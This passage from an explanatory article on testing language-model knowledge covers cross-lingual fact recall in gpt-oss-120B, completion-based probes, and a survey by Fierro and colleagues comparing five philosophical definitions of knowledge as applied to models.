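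The study's figures suggest that some of the facts unknown in Arabic aren't missing from the model. For gpt-oss-120B, 75.2% of the facts were unknown in Arabic and 67.2% in English. So at least 8% of the facts, or about one in nine of those unknown in Arabic, must have been at least weakly known in English. Lucky guesses and grading differences could account for some of these, but the others look like facts that the model has stored but can't produce in Arabic.

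The paper partly concedes the point by allowing that the cause might be "irrecoverable extraction". That claim also goes beyond its tests, which included neither hints nor the original context. The dataset contains the Wikipedia sentence behind each fact, so researchers could cut many of these sentences off just before the answer and have the models complete them. The same test on events after the models' training would show how often the models can guess the ending. If they completed the Arabic facts no more accurately than that, the case for missing knowledge would be much stronger.

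### Five philosophical definitions

A choice of criterion can also express a view about what knowledge is. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five definitions from philosophy to language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each:

| Definition | What a test would look for | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
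|---|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits with the model's other beliefs | Confident right answers to the question and to whatever follows from it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | A right answer, plus sound reasoning or a source in the training data | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic state that other concepts can't explain | The fact in some store of knowledge inside the model | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
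| Belief that comes from intellectual virtue | A right answer that the model reached by aiming at the truth, not by luck | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | Mostly right answers to relevant related questions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Closed-book tests come closest to the first definition, but they usually don't check its requirement about other beliefs. If a model answered "Oasis" to the Boardwalk question but also stated that Oasis had never played in Manchester, it would pass an ordinary test without meeting this definition. Checks for guessing fit the fourth definition better. Primed completion resembles the third, the least popular with both groups, although researchers can use it without claiming that storing information amounts to knowing it.

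Fierro and colleagues give an example in which the definitions lead to opposite conclusions. Llama 3 8B answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Under the first definition, this contradiction means that the model doesn't know platypuses are mammals. Under the last definition, the model does know this, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs is right in most cases. The model also passes the test for justified belief, since it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals.

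The contradiction is less clear than the example requires. People also say that mammals don't lay eggs, usually meaning it as a rule with exceptions. Asking the model whether any mammals lay eggs would show whether its beliefs really conflict.

The survey's wording has similar problems. It left out the requirement that beliefs fit together, and its description of the predictive definition used the word "useful", which the researchers think may have misled some people.

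When the survey asked whether language models know things now, 11% of philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Among computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. The researchers suggest that such disagreements come from slightly different definitions. Definitions can explain only part of the disagreement, because majorities of both groups accepted the one based on intellectual virtue. The two groups may also disagree about whether anything a language model does can count as aiming at the truth, which none of the ten criteria for the Boardwalk question tests.
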